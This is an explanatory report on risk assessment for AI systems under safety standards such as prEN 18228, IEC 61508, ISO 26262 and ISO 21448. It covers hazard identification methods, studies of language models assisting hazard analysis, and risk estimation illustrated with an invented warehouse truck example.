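# Risk assessment and mitigation for AI systems under safety standards

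## What does a safety standard ask of an AI system?

A safety standard is an agreement among engineers, manufacturers, regulators and other interested parties on how to keep a class of products from hurting people. Most of the standards that matter for AI come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), or from their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. Committees of experts write each standard, and national bodies vote on it. Companies can choose whether to follow it, though a law or contract may give them a reason to.

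Safety standards for AI systems take their method from older standards for products such as lifts, pacemakers and chemical plants. The supplier, whom European law calls the provider, has to work out how the system could cause harm, judge how serious and how likely that harm is, lower the risk, test the result and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The newer documents mostly deal with the added difficulty that a neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so nobody writes down how it should respond to each input.

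Safety standards for AI systems tend to prescribe a process without setting a required level of safety. For example, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), a draft standard that supports the European Union's 2024 AI Act, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify an acceptable level. The same standard can therefore cover both an exam-scoring program and a machine controller, but two careful providers could follow it fully and still end up with products that are not equally safe.

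### Harm, hazard, risk and residual risk

Safety standards take much of their shared vocabulary from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for the committees that write them. *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and a *hazardous situation* is a circumstance that exposes people to a hazard. *Risk* is the probability of harm combined with its severity.

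Suppose a hospital uses a program that sorts chest scans by urgency. The hazard is that the program may rank an urgent scan as routine. On a quiet night, this has no effect because a doctor reads every scan within minutes. On a busy night, a patient with a collapsed lung waits behind forty healthy people. This is the hazardous situation, and the harm is the injury that the delay causes. The hospital could lower the risk by hiring a second doctor for busy nights, but the hazard would remain the same because the program would not have changed.

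The European draft extends harm beyond physical injury because the AI Act protects fundamental rights alongside health and safety. The draft therefore covers a hiring program that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, even though the program causes no physical injury. The draft is narrower on property damage. Its introduction includes damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure where that damage can affect people's health, safety or rights. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI and safety equipment that engineers usually cite as TR 5469, counts damage to property as harm in its own right.

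*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the provider has taken measures. It is practically never zero, and ISO/IEC's report allows for this by defining safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable". A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, in view of the current state of the art. In CEN-CENELEC's draft, "state of the art" means what the field now generally accepts as good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. A provider can therefore decline to use an untried technique. But once that technique becomes ordinary practice, a risk that was tolerable without it may no longer be, so a judgement that a system is safe can go out of date even if the system doesn't change.

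### The risk management loop

Guide 51 uses these terms to define a procedure that most safety standards repeat in different words. The provider first states who will use the product and for what, including foreseeable misuse. The provider then identifies the hazards, estimates the risk from each, and evaluates that risk by comparing it with the criterion for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, the provider reduces it, then estimates and evaluates the residual risk, and repeats these steps until the residual risk is tolerable. The repetition is necessary because a measure that reduces one risk can create new hazards. For example, an alarm for every doubtful scan makes a missed case less likely at first, but after a week of false alarms the staff may start to ignore it.

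The clauses of prEN 18228 follow this procedure closely. Clause 4 comes before any analysis and covers the provider's own organisation. Management has to run and review the process and make sure that staff are competent. The provider also needs acceptability criteria, a risk management plan and a risk management file, which holds the records the process produces. It makes sense to fix the criteria this early, because a provider who sets them after seeing the results will be tempted to choose criteria the system already meets.

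Clause 5 ties the process to the system's life cycle, from conception to retirement. Clause 6, on risk analysis, starts with the *intended purpose*, meaning the use, context and conditions for which the provider supplies the system. CEN-CENELEC take this definition from the AI Act. It draws on sales material as well as the instructions and technical documentation, so a brochure that promises more than the manual adds to what the provider must analyse. The provider then considers *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside the intended purpose, deliberate or not, that can result from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. After that, the provider looks for system characteristics that affect risk, identifies hazards, hazardous situations and the scenarios that connect them, and estimates the risk. Clause 7 covers risk evaluation.

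Clause 8 covers testing, including temporary tests outside the laboratory in the setting where people will use the system. Clause 9 covers risk control and sets a hierarchy of measures. Broadly, the provider should first look for a safer design, then add protective measures, and rely on information and training last. A provider who changes the system under clause 9 has to verify that the change works, and the results can require a return to clause 6, so the work does not always follow the order of the clauses.

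The draft separates the judgement of the risk that remains after individual risks are controlled (clause 9) from the judgement of the system's *overall residual risk* (clause 10). The separate judgement is useful because small risks add up. If a system has fifty independent hazards, each with a one in 10,000 chance of seriously injuring somebody in a given year, each hazard might pass on its own. But the chance of at least one such injury in the year is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰, or about one in 200, which might not pass.

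Clause 11 contains a review of the whole process, and clause 12 extends the work beyond the sale, when the provider collects information about the system, reviews it and acts on it. This matters more for an AI system than for a ladder, because the hospital (the *deployer* in the AI Act's terms) may buy a new scanner whose images look slightly different, and the program may then rank them less accurately even though its code hasn't changed.

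### Risks to people and risks to the organisation

Business managers usually mean something else by risk. ISO 31000, a general guideline on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives can be an organisation's own, and the effect can be good, so the chance that a new product will sell far better than planned is a risk in this sense. ISO/IEC's report gives both definitions and treats both as valid for AI, but uses only the one about harm in the rest of its text.

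Under a product safety standard, a measure reduces risk only if it makes the harm less likely or less severe. If the maker of the scan-sorting program buys liability insurance, the threat to the company's finances falls, so a risk manager using ISO 31000 may reasonably record an improvement. But the patient with the collapsed lung is as likely to die as before, so the insurance doesn't count as risk reduction under a product safety standard.

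ISO/IEC 42001 is mainly an organisational standard. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to govern its work with AI. It also requires the organisation to assess how its AI systems may affect individuals and society. An auditor can certify the organisation against the standard, but the certificate covers the management system, so a buyer cannot infer from it that the residual risk of any particular product is acceptable.

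ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, is about the product, and prEN 18228 clearly draws on it. CEN-CENELEC take the definition of the risk management file from ISO 14971. They take the definition of risk management from a guide for writers of medical device standards and add a reference to the life cycle of the AI system. The draft's scope also excludes "managing risk faced by organizations". A separate European standard, EN 18286, covers the provider's quality management.

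### Random failures, systematic failures and learned components

Many products depend on a control or protection system to keep people safe. *Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on such a system working correctly. Its parent standard is IEC 61508, and several industries have modelled their own standards on it. A *safety function*, such as an emergency stop, is meant to prevent or reduce harm, and IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels to grade how reliably it must work.

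Safety engineers classify failures by cause. A *random* hardware failure occurs when a part wears out or breaks. Engineers can't predict when a given relay will fail, but they can estimate a failure rate from records of thousands of relays, and adding a second relay makes losing the function less likely. A *systematic* failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design mistake or a wrong instruction in a manual, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documents removes it. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. Running a second copy of the same program does not help much, because both copies make the same mistake on the same input. According to ISO/IEC's report, the discipline concentrated on random failures while safety functions ran on hardware alone, and shifted its attention to systematic ones as software spread.

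The main defence against systematic failure is disciplined development, all of which depends on a specification. Engineers write the specification, derive the design from it, check each stage against the one before, and test that the finished software meets every requirement.

For a learned component the specification is incomplete from the start. An engineer can require that a press stop whenever a hand enters the danger zone. Nobody can write down, in terms of pixel values, what a hand looks like in every glove, at every angle and in every light. Developers instead collect images, label them and let a training procedure find a rule that fits. The images do the work of the missing specification, and they can never cover everything. ISO/IEC's report accordingly describes machine learning as driven less by specification and more by data, and the absence of a specification in advance heads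 its list of problems for verification and validation. (*Verification* checks that a system meets its specified requirements, and *validation* that it serves its intended use safely.)

If the training images contain no hands in black gloves, the model may be wrong about black gloves, and a reviewer has no document that would reveal the omission. The report's introduction, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical national edition, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), adds that further training on common cases can steer a model away from rare but real ones. A component that keeps learning in use is a greater problem, because its behaviour moves away from what the developers tested.

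The failures of a learned component are still systematic. A network that no longer learns will usually repeat an error whenever it is given the same image, and fixing the error means changing the data, the training or the design. The developer has no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining may fix the errors with black gloves but cause others.

A component can also cause harm without malfunctioning. A network that misses a hand in strong glare may be running exactly as its developers built it. ISO 26262, the car industry's counterpart to IEC 61508, covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour but not nominal performance. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026), part of the draft for the standard's next edition, keeps this limit. ISO 21448 fills the gap for road vehicles with what it calls the safety of the intended functionality. ISO/PAS 8800, a later document on AI in road vehicles, covers both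 the insufficient performance and the malfunctioning behaviour of AI (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2024).

ISO/IEC's report accepts that developers can show a model to be compatible with functional safety requirements where a known scientific relationship links its inputs to its outputs. The report classifies AI by technology class and usage level. Developers can build and review class I technology with existing standards, class II needs additional methods, and no sufficient set of methods is known for class III. The usage level describes how close the AI comes to the safety function. A network that decides when the press must stop is at level A1, while AI used only as a tool during development is at level B. A network that only slows the press early, so that the ordinary safety system has to step in less often, is at level C, and one that cannot affect the safety function is at level D. The easiest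 way to satisfy a functional safety standard will often be to keep the learned component out of the safety function.

### The main standards and their state in December 2026

The documents differ in status. A technical report (TR) provides information and contains no requirements. A technical specification (TS) or a publicly available specification (PAS) can contain requirements, but needs less agreement to be published than a full international standard. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

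The final vote on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects the text in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new edition clarifies how its scope relates to AI, but limits the related requirements to hazard and risk analysis and refers to guidance elsewhere. A draft of the scope, published by the British standards body BSI as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, gives more detail. Under this draft, the standard applies to class I software as it stands, and to class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not apply to class III software, although the safety integrity level of the hardware that runs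 such software is still meaningful.

TS 22440 is the successor to TR 5469, and a joint group from the AI and functional safety committees is writing it. Part 1, whose abstract appears in *Artificial intelligence*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, will contain the requirements. Part 2 will contain guidance and Part 3 examples. The latest public step was the end of the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 in April 2026, as recorded in ISO/IEC's project entry, *Artificial intelligence*. If the new IEC 61508 comes out first and keeps the draft's scope, it will refer developers of class II software to requirements that have not yet been published.

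The European draft has reached public comment and can still change. The German comment period ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). For road vehicles, ISO (2026) registered proposals in February for two new parts of PAS 8800, one on definitions and concepts and the other on general requirements.

| Standard | What it asks for | State in early December 2026 |
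|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | A managed safety life cycle for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions, in any industry | Second edition (2010) still the published one; IEC closed the vote on the third on 13 November |
| ISO 26262 | Functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in production road vehicles, against malfunctions | 2018 edition still the published one; ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the new Part 8 on 14 October |
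| ISO 21448 | Control of hazards in road vehicles that arise without a malfunction, from limits of the function or from foreseeable misuse | First edition, 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements, data quality, protective architecture, testing and evidence for AI in road vehicles | First edition, 2024; two new parts at the proposal stage |
| UL 4600 | A safety case, that is, a structured argument with evidence, for autonomous products such as driverless vehicles | Third edition, 2023 |
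| ISO 14971 | A risk management process for medical devices, before and after sale | Third edition, 2019 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No requirements; describes risk factors and methods for AI in safety functions, AI under the control of safety functions, and AI as a development tool | Published January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements, guidance and examples on the same subjects, for use with functional safety standards | In preparation; comments on the draft of Part 3 closed in April |
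| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system for organisations that develop, provide or use AI | First edition, December 2023 |
| prEN 18228 | A risk management process for providers of AI systems, covering health, safety and fundamental rights | Draft of May 2026; DIN closed the German comment period on 11 November |

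## How are an AI system's hazards found?

A provider can't estimate, reduce or test for a hazard that nobody has thought of, so every later step of the risk management process depends on identifying hazards first. People who write down what worries them tend to list dangers they have already met. Safety engineers therefore use methods for examining a system piece by piece. Most of these methods are older than modern machine learning, and engineers disagree about how well they suit a component that has learned its behaviour from examples.

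An invented example shows the difficulty. A driverless truck carries pallets around a warehouse where people also work on foot. A neural network processes images from the truck's camera, and a controller applies the brakes when the network detects a person in the truck's path. When a worker in a dark coat crouches to pick up a box, the network fails to detect the worker and the truck keeps going.

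### Setting the boundary

The analysis starts by describing where and how people will use the system. The truck's intended purpose is to move pallets between the racks and the loading bays. Its *operational design domain* is the set of operating conditions in which it should work properly, for example indoors, on a dry and level floor, with the main lights on. The term comes from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes defining such a domain for AI systems in general and argues that general-purpose models lack one.

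Pai (2025) argues in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a learned component's domain has to describe how often different inputs occur, as well as which conditions are permitted. The truck's domain permits dark coats, but its developers also need to know how many workers wear them. It could be one in a hundred or, in an unheated warehouse in January, nearly everybody.

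The provider also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. A manager may switch off half the lights on the night shift to save money, or a tired worker may ride on the truck. These actions fall outside the intended purpose but are predictable. The worker who crouches to pick up a box isn't misusing anything. The provider could try to exclude this case by stating in the manual that people must stand upright near the truck, but no warehouse could follow that rule, so the risk would stay the same.

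Within this boundary, CEN-CENELEC's draft links each hazard to a harm through a *risk scenario* and a hazardous situation. A risk scenario is, in effect, the course of events that turns the hazard into a hazardous situation. For the truck, the hazard is that the network may fail to detect a person. In the risk scenario, a worker in a dark coat crouches in a dim aisle, the network detects nobody, and the controller keeps the truck moving. The hazardous situation is that the worker is in front of a truck that won't brake, and the harm is a crushing injury. An entry that said only "the network may miss a person" would be correct, but developers couldn't use it to decide which images to collect or which situations to test.

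### Failure modes, fault trees and guidewords

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team lists a system's components, asks how each one could fail, and traces the effect of that failure on the whole system. It then scores each failure for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect. In the version that *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes, the team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, which it uses to decide which failures to address first.

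For the truck, an FMEA would quickly identify a cracked lens, a loose camera cable and an overheated processor. It would probably also include the line "network does not detect person", but that line doesn't show what conditions make the network fail. The team would list the dark coat only if someone thought of it. Frequency is also hard to score. A manufacturer can supply failure rates for a relay, but learned detectors such as YOLO come without error specifications, as *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) points out. Because an FMEA mostly examines one component at a time, it can also miss harm that needs several things to go wrong together.

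*Fault tree analysis* works in the opposite direction. The team starts with an unwanted event, such as the truck hitting a person, and asks what could directly cause it. It then asks the same question about each cause until it reaches basic events that need no further explanation. "Or" gates join causes that are each sufficient, and "and" gates join causes that must occur together. The truck hits a person if it fails to brake *and* the person doesn't get out of the way. It fails to brake if the brakes fail *or* the controller fails *or* the network misses the person. The tree shows that a single missed detection defeats the braking function. However, it normally ends at "the network misses the person" and doesn't explain why that would happen, which is what the developers most need to know.

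A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) is a structured group discussion that engineers use mainly in process industries such as chemical manufacturing. The team divides the system into nodes and applies guidewords such as "no", "more", "late" or "other than" to what should happen at each one. It records each deviation it finds in a worksheet. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) uses typical worksheet columns: deviation, cause, consequence, safeguard and recommendation.

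HAZOP is useful for a learned component because the team can apply the guidewords to the network's output without understanding how the network works inside. "No" means the network misses a person, "late" means it detects the person too late for the truck to stop, "more" means it places the person farther away than they are, and "other than" means it mistakes the person for a pallet. A team that thinks of detection as yes-or-no could easily overlook the distance error. But the causes the team can list in the "cause" column still depend on what it knows about the network.

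This dependence on experience is a general weakness of the traditional methods. According to *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026), these methods handle several simultaneous risks poorly and mostly guide analysts through scenarios that somebody already knows or suspects.

### Accidents in which every part works

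*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) comes from Nancy Leveson's work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) explains that it rests on the idea that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed, rather than with a broken component.

The analyst first names the losses to prevent, then the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a dangerous state of the whole system, which is closer to what safety standards call a "hazardous situation". Next, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls what, and with which feedback. The analyst checks each control action for four types of *unsafe control actions* and turns each one found into a safety constraint. Finally, the analyst asks what could lead the system to break that constraint.

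For the truck, the loss is an injury to somebody on foot, and the hazard is that the truck is moving towards a person and is too close to stop. The control structure includes the network, the controller, the brakes and the shift supervisor who decides when people may work in the aisles. Taking "brake" as the control action gives four entries:

- The controller doesn't brake when a person is in the path.
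- The controller brakes hard for nobody, and the load slides onto a person beside the truck.
- The controller brakes too late.
- The controller releases the brake too soon, while the person is still in the path.

Early release of the brake is easy to overlook. Suppose the truck stops correctly for a standing worker, who then crouches to pick up a box. The network stops detecting the worker, so the controller treats the aisle as clear and the truck moves off. The matching constraint is that the controller must not release the brake merely because a detection has disappeared. An FMEA would probably record the missed detection, but none of its steps prompts the team to ask what happens if the network misses somebody after the truck has stopped.

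STPA also covers the supervisor, who may have sent people into a dim aisle without knowing that the network needs light. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends the method for the most capable AI models because people can study the system around a model even where they can't interpret the model itself. But an analysis of the surrounding system may not cover the training data. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) therefore presents an extension, DeepSTPA, that adds control actions from the development process and a more detailed model of what the learned component does. When DeepSTPA's developers compared the two methods, plain STPA identified only some of the hazards, while DeepSTPA gave more complete results but took longer.

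There is little independent evidence on which method finds the most hazards. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared FMEA, fault trees and STPA by having participants analyse safety-critical software. On average, participants who used STPA were 12% more effective than those who used FMEA and 21% more effective than those who used fault trees, and both differences were statistically significant. They also took 22 minutes longer than the FMEA users and 28 minutes longer than the fault tree users. Because the experiment was about software in general, it is only indirect evidence for using STPA on learned components.

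*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) reports three FMEAs and three STPAs of the development of text-to-image models, all led by its first author. The FMEAs produced ranked lists of failure modes and the STPAs produced unsafe control actions with safety requirements, so counting the findings can't show which method did better. According to the paper, the choice of scope can also change the results drastically. A team that analyses only the truck's network will find different hazards from one that includes the warehouse, whichever method it uses.

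### Triggering conditions

ISO 21448 directly addresses what makes a working system perform badly, a question the fault tree left open. The standard is for road vehicles, so it doesn't apply to the warehouse truck, but its method can be used there too. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard clause by clause.

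Under clause 6, the team looks for hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. The standard's example is an automatic emergency brake that activates when the road is clear. The car behind may crash into the vehicle or a passenger may fall, even though nothing has broken. The team can exclude a behaviour only if each hazard it causes is generally controllable or harmless. The search explicitly extends beyond the operational design domain.

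Clause 7 then calls for identifying the functional insufficiencies behind such behaviour and the *triggering conditions* that bring them out. In the truck, the insufficiency is that the network is poor at recognising people with an unusual outline and little contrast against the background. The triggering condition is a crouching person in a dark coat in a dim aisle. The network might handle a crouching posture, a dark coat or dim light alone and still fail when all three occur together.

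The operational design domain is a good place to start looking for hazards. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how to get from the domain to triggering conditions, then to scenarios, and then to concrete tests. The team can go through light, clothing, posture, floor and load and ask which values would make detection harder. Light deserves early attention, since *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) lists illumination among the changes that learned perception is vulnerable to. But the combinations soon become unmanageable. Six attributes with five values each already give 15,625 combinations, and the list leaves out any attribute that nobody thought of.

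ISO 21448 deals with this by dividing scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

"Known" means known to the developers. The crouching worker scenario is in area 3 until an analyst thinks of it or a test reveals it. It then moves to area 2, and to area 1 once the developers have dealt with it and shown that the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody can count the scenarios in area 3, so the standard requires a separate evaluation of the risk from unknown scenarios.

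Software can do some of the searching. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a tool that generates layouts with blocked views, clutter and narrow passages, and runs a navigation system through them in a simulator. When the system violates a safety limit, the tool flags an area 3 scenario for the engineers. The layouts use simple symbolic positions instead of realistic images. This makes the search manageable, but the tool would probably never find a hazard that depends on appearance, such as the dark coat.

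### Khlaaf's objection and the replies

In a paper published by the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf argues that AI developers have borrowed the wrong methods from safety engineering. FMEA and fault trees come from hardware safety, where engineers can measure random failures, whereas software failures are systematic. Machine learning differs from hardware even more, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. In Khlaaf's view, treating such failures as random is technically infeasible and draws attention away from the design problems that cause them. A method that looks at single components will also miss behaviour that emerges from the system as a whole.

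Khlaaf would still use FMEA for hardware components, but as part of a wider system analysis, such as the one in the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, and alongside STPA and safety cases. Khlaaf also divides the operational design domain into headings, including application, users and protected characteristics, that the analyst has to consider for every hazard. One worked example is a skin cancer classifier whose training data represents some populations poorly. The trigger is its use on non-white skin, and the effect is a higher risk of missing a cancer, even though no component has failed in the way FMEA was designed to analyse.

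Khlaaf makes a related argument against AI researchers who equate safety with alignment, meaning that a system's goals and behaviour match human values. A system can do exactly what its designers intended and still be unsafe. For example, an automated car may have a system requirement to move into the correct lane before a turn, and a safety requirement not to cross a lane boundary if this forces other road users, travelling at legal speeds, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. The car can meet the first requirement while violating the second. Similarly, a warehouse truck that brakes for every person *it detects* may meet its specification and still run over the worker in the dark coat. This argument is hard to dispute, and safety standards already reflect it by defining hazards in terms of harm.

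The objection to component methods is more contested. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, agrees that the errors of a trained network are systematic. But the inputs vary, and some are more common than others. If the network gets certain images wrong, and those images make up 3% of what the camera sees, then the network is wrong 3% of the time even though no single error is random. Formally, the probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs to which the model responds incorrectly:

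P(failure) = Σₓ 1[f(x) is wrong] · P(x)

Here f(x) is the model's response to input x, and the bracketed term is 1 if the response is wrong and 0 otherwise. Given such a probability, analysts can include the network in a fault tree as a basic event, provided everyone reads the event as insufficient performance rather than a broken part.

Pai tries this on a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. Under the fault tree, the system may miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The network examines twelve images, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of seven or more misses is about 1 in 20,000, which meets the target.

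Almost all of that safety comes from assuming independence. Pai offers a justification for this assumption, but consecutive images show the same sign in much the same light. If whatever hides the sign in the first image also hides it in the other eleven, the chance of missing it in all twelve is 1 in 10. The assumption would be especially hard to defend for the warehouse truck, because a dark coat stays dark across images.

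*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) adapts the older methods differently. It starts from known weaknesses of neural networks, such as poor generalisation, slow response and lack of robustness, and applies the car industry's hazard and threat analyses to them. One entry traces a missed detection to a shift in the data, which at least gives a team a reason to ask how the people in its warehouse differ from those in the training images.

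These replies show that the older methods can still be useful. Pai's fault tree shows how good the network has to be, but it starts from a missed detection already identified as dangerous. It doesn't help discover the dark coat, so Khlaaf's objection mostly holds for finding hazards. A provider of a system like the truck has good reason to use STPA and a search for triggering conditions first, and then a fault tree to work out what the results require of each part.

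### Language models as assistants

All these methods take a lot of expert time, and engineers have begun to try large language models (LLMs) as assistants. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on the subject from 2023 to 2026. Prompting was the main technique in 38 of them, and another 26 discussed ideas without a full implementation. The prompting studies got useful drafts quickly, but also reported that the models missed rare hazards and produced duplicate and generic entries. Many papers relied on small or public examples, which the models may have seen in training.

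The largest recent test comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*. They collected 3,000 hazard analyses from industrial car projects and gave nine models, including GPT-5.5, the task of reproducing the experts' work on 1,000 of them. The models nearly always named the right people at risk. They did much worse at describing how the hazardous event would unfold in the given scenario, where the best score was 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case the experts described a car that accelerates by itself on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote of a straight road and left out the distance. (The paper's summary of that scenario doesn't mention a slope either, so the comparison may be a little harsh.)

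The models were also poor at assigning the risk class that ISO 26262 derives from severity, exposure and controllability. The best macro-F1, a score that weights rare and common classes equally, was 0.261 out of 1. A few simple rules scored 0.171, better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the share of safety-relevant cases that they wrongly put in the lowest class rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Every case involved the same malfunction, unintended drive force, and the models received both it and the resulting hazard in the input. The test therefore measures how well the models describe and rate a hazard, but gives little evidence of whether they would find one.

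Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, had four older models, including GPT-4o, fill in HAZOP worksheets from the same plant diagram. All four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid, so a high similarity score can be misleading. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA on their own and found that both failed to use systems thinking, which is the main reason to choose STPA.

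LLMs have done better in other studies. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy when LLMs complete individual STPA tasks on real models built by engineers and researchers. Filling in one step of a sound analysis is probably much easier than producing the whole analysis. Access to reference material also seems to help. In *Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly*, GPT-4.1 reached a hazard recall of 92% with retrieved documents and a knowledge graph. All these LLMs are older than the strongest ones of December 2026, so current LLMs may well do better.

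Tetteh and colleagues' STPA tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The model can still leave out a controller, because it also draws up the control structure. If it leaves out the shift supervisor, for example, the tool creates no slots for the supervisor's decisions.

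An incomplete AI draft may also affect the engineers who review it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that they will tend to think in the draft's categories, spend most of their time checking what it contains, and doubt themselves when they notice something missing. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also cut the time for the analysis. The paper compares four ways of working and concludes that all of these effects operate when the AI writes the first draft and people review it. They are weaker or absent when people and AI work independently and merge their results, when people finish their own analysis before asking the AI to find gaps, or when the AI only handles formatting and cross-references.

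This is a theory, and Siddique supports it mainly with research from other fields. In one field experiment with 758 consultants, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Even if the theory is wrong, the truck's engineers lose only some time by writing their own list of hazards before they open the model's.

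## How is risk estimated, and how much is acceptable?

Once hazards are listed, the provider needs an estimate of each risk and a criterion to compare it with, to decide which hazards need work and when the work can stop. The estimate rests mostly on evidence, but the criterion is a decision about how much harm other people should have to put up with, and engineers, lawyers and regulators still argue about who should make it.

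### The truck's first estimate

Many teams begin with verbal scales. The US military standard MIL-STD-882E has four severity categories, from negligible to catastrophic, and a probability scale from improbable to frequent. Because people understand these words differently, an appendix attaches numbers to them. "Remote" covers any chance from one in a million to one in a thousand over an item's life, so one remote hazard can be nearly a thousand times as likely as another.

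A numerical estimate instead follows the risk scenario and multiplies its steps. For the warehouse truck, all the figures are invented. The truck meets a person in its path twice an hour, the network misses 1 person in 10,000, and 1 miss in 10 causes an injury, because most people notice the truck and get out of the way:

2 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ injuries an hour

This is one injury in 50,000 hours of operation. The provider's criterion is 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour, or one in ten million hours, so the risk has to fall by a factor of 200.

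None of these factors is exact. If the miss rate and the share of misses that injure someone could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true risk is between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 8 × 10⁻⁵ injuries an hour, and the necessary reduction is between 50-fold and 800-fold. The miss rate is also an average over everyone the truck meets, so a worker who spends the day crouching in a dark coat runs a much higher risk than the average.

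The choice of unit can make the same risk look large or small. Here, the chance of injury is 1 in 100,000 per encounter, but a truck that runs 4,000 hours a year causes an average of 0.08 injuries a year, and a warehouse with 50 such trucks should expect four. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) warns that providers may pick whichever interpretation of "probability" suits them. A frequentist may put the probability of an event at zero if it has never occurred in the data, which gives providers a reason to collect little data. Someone watching one truck for 1,000 hours would have a 98% chance of seeing no injury. A Bayesian starts from a prior estimate and updates it, so the result doesn't drop to zero. The paper suggests requiring estimates under several methods rather than one.

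### Safety integrity levels and the car industry's grades

Once a provider knows how much risk reduction it needs, it can work out how reliable a safety function has to be. IEC 61508 expresses this reliability in failure-rate bands, with one set for functions that work continuously or are needed more than once a year and another for functions needed less often.

| Safety integrity level | Continuous or frequent use: dangerous failures per hour | Use at most once a year: probability of failing when needed |
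|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

Suppose the truck had a separate safety function that stopped it whenever the network missed somebody. The network misses a person about once in 5,000 hours, so a truck that runs 4,000 hours a year would need this function slightly less than once a year, and the right-hand column applies. To cut the risk 200-fold on its own, the function could fail at most once in every 200 times it was needed, or 5 × 10⁻³, which is in the band for level 2. The risk would fall this much only if the function didn't tend to fail on the same people as the network, and a second camera could have just as much trouble with the dark coat.

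The bands in the table are targets for random hardware failures. For systematic failures, IEC 61508 prescribes development methods that become stricter as the level rises. Many of these methods can't be applied to a learned component because it has no complete specification. The network's 2 × 10⁻⁴ misses an hour are 20 times too many even for level 1, but a much lower miss rate alone would still not qualify it for a level.

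ISO 26262 reaches its grades without estimating how often a part will fail. The team assumes that a malfunction has happened and grades the result on three scales:

- *Severity* runs from S1, for light and moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive.
- *Exposure* runs from E1 to E4 and describes how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. E4 means more than 10% of operating time, or a situation that comes up on almost every drive.
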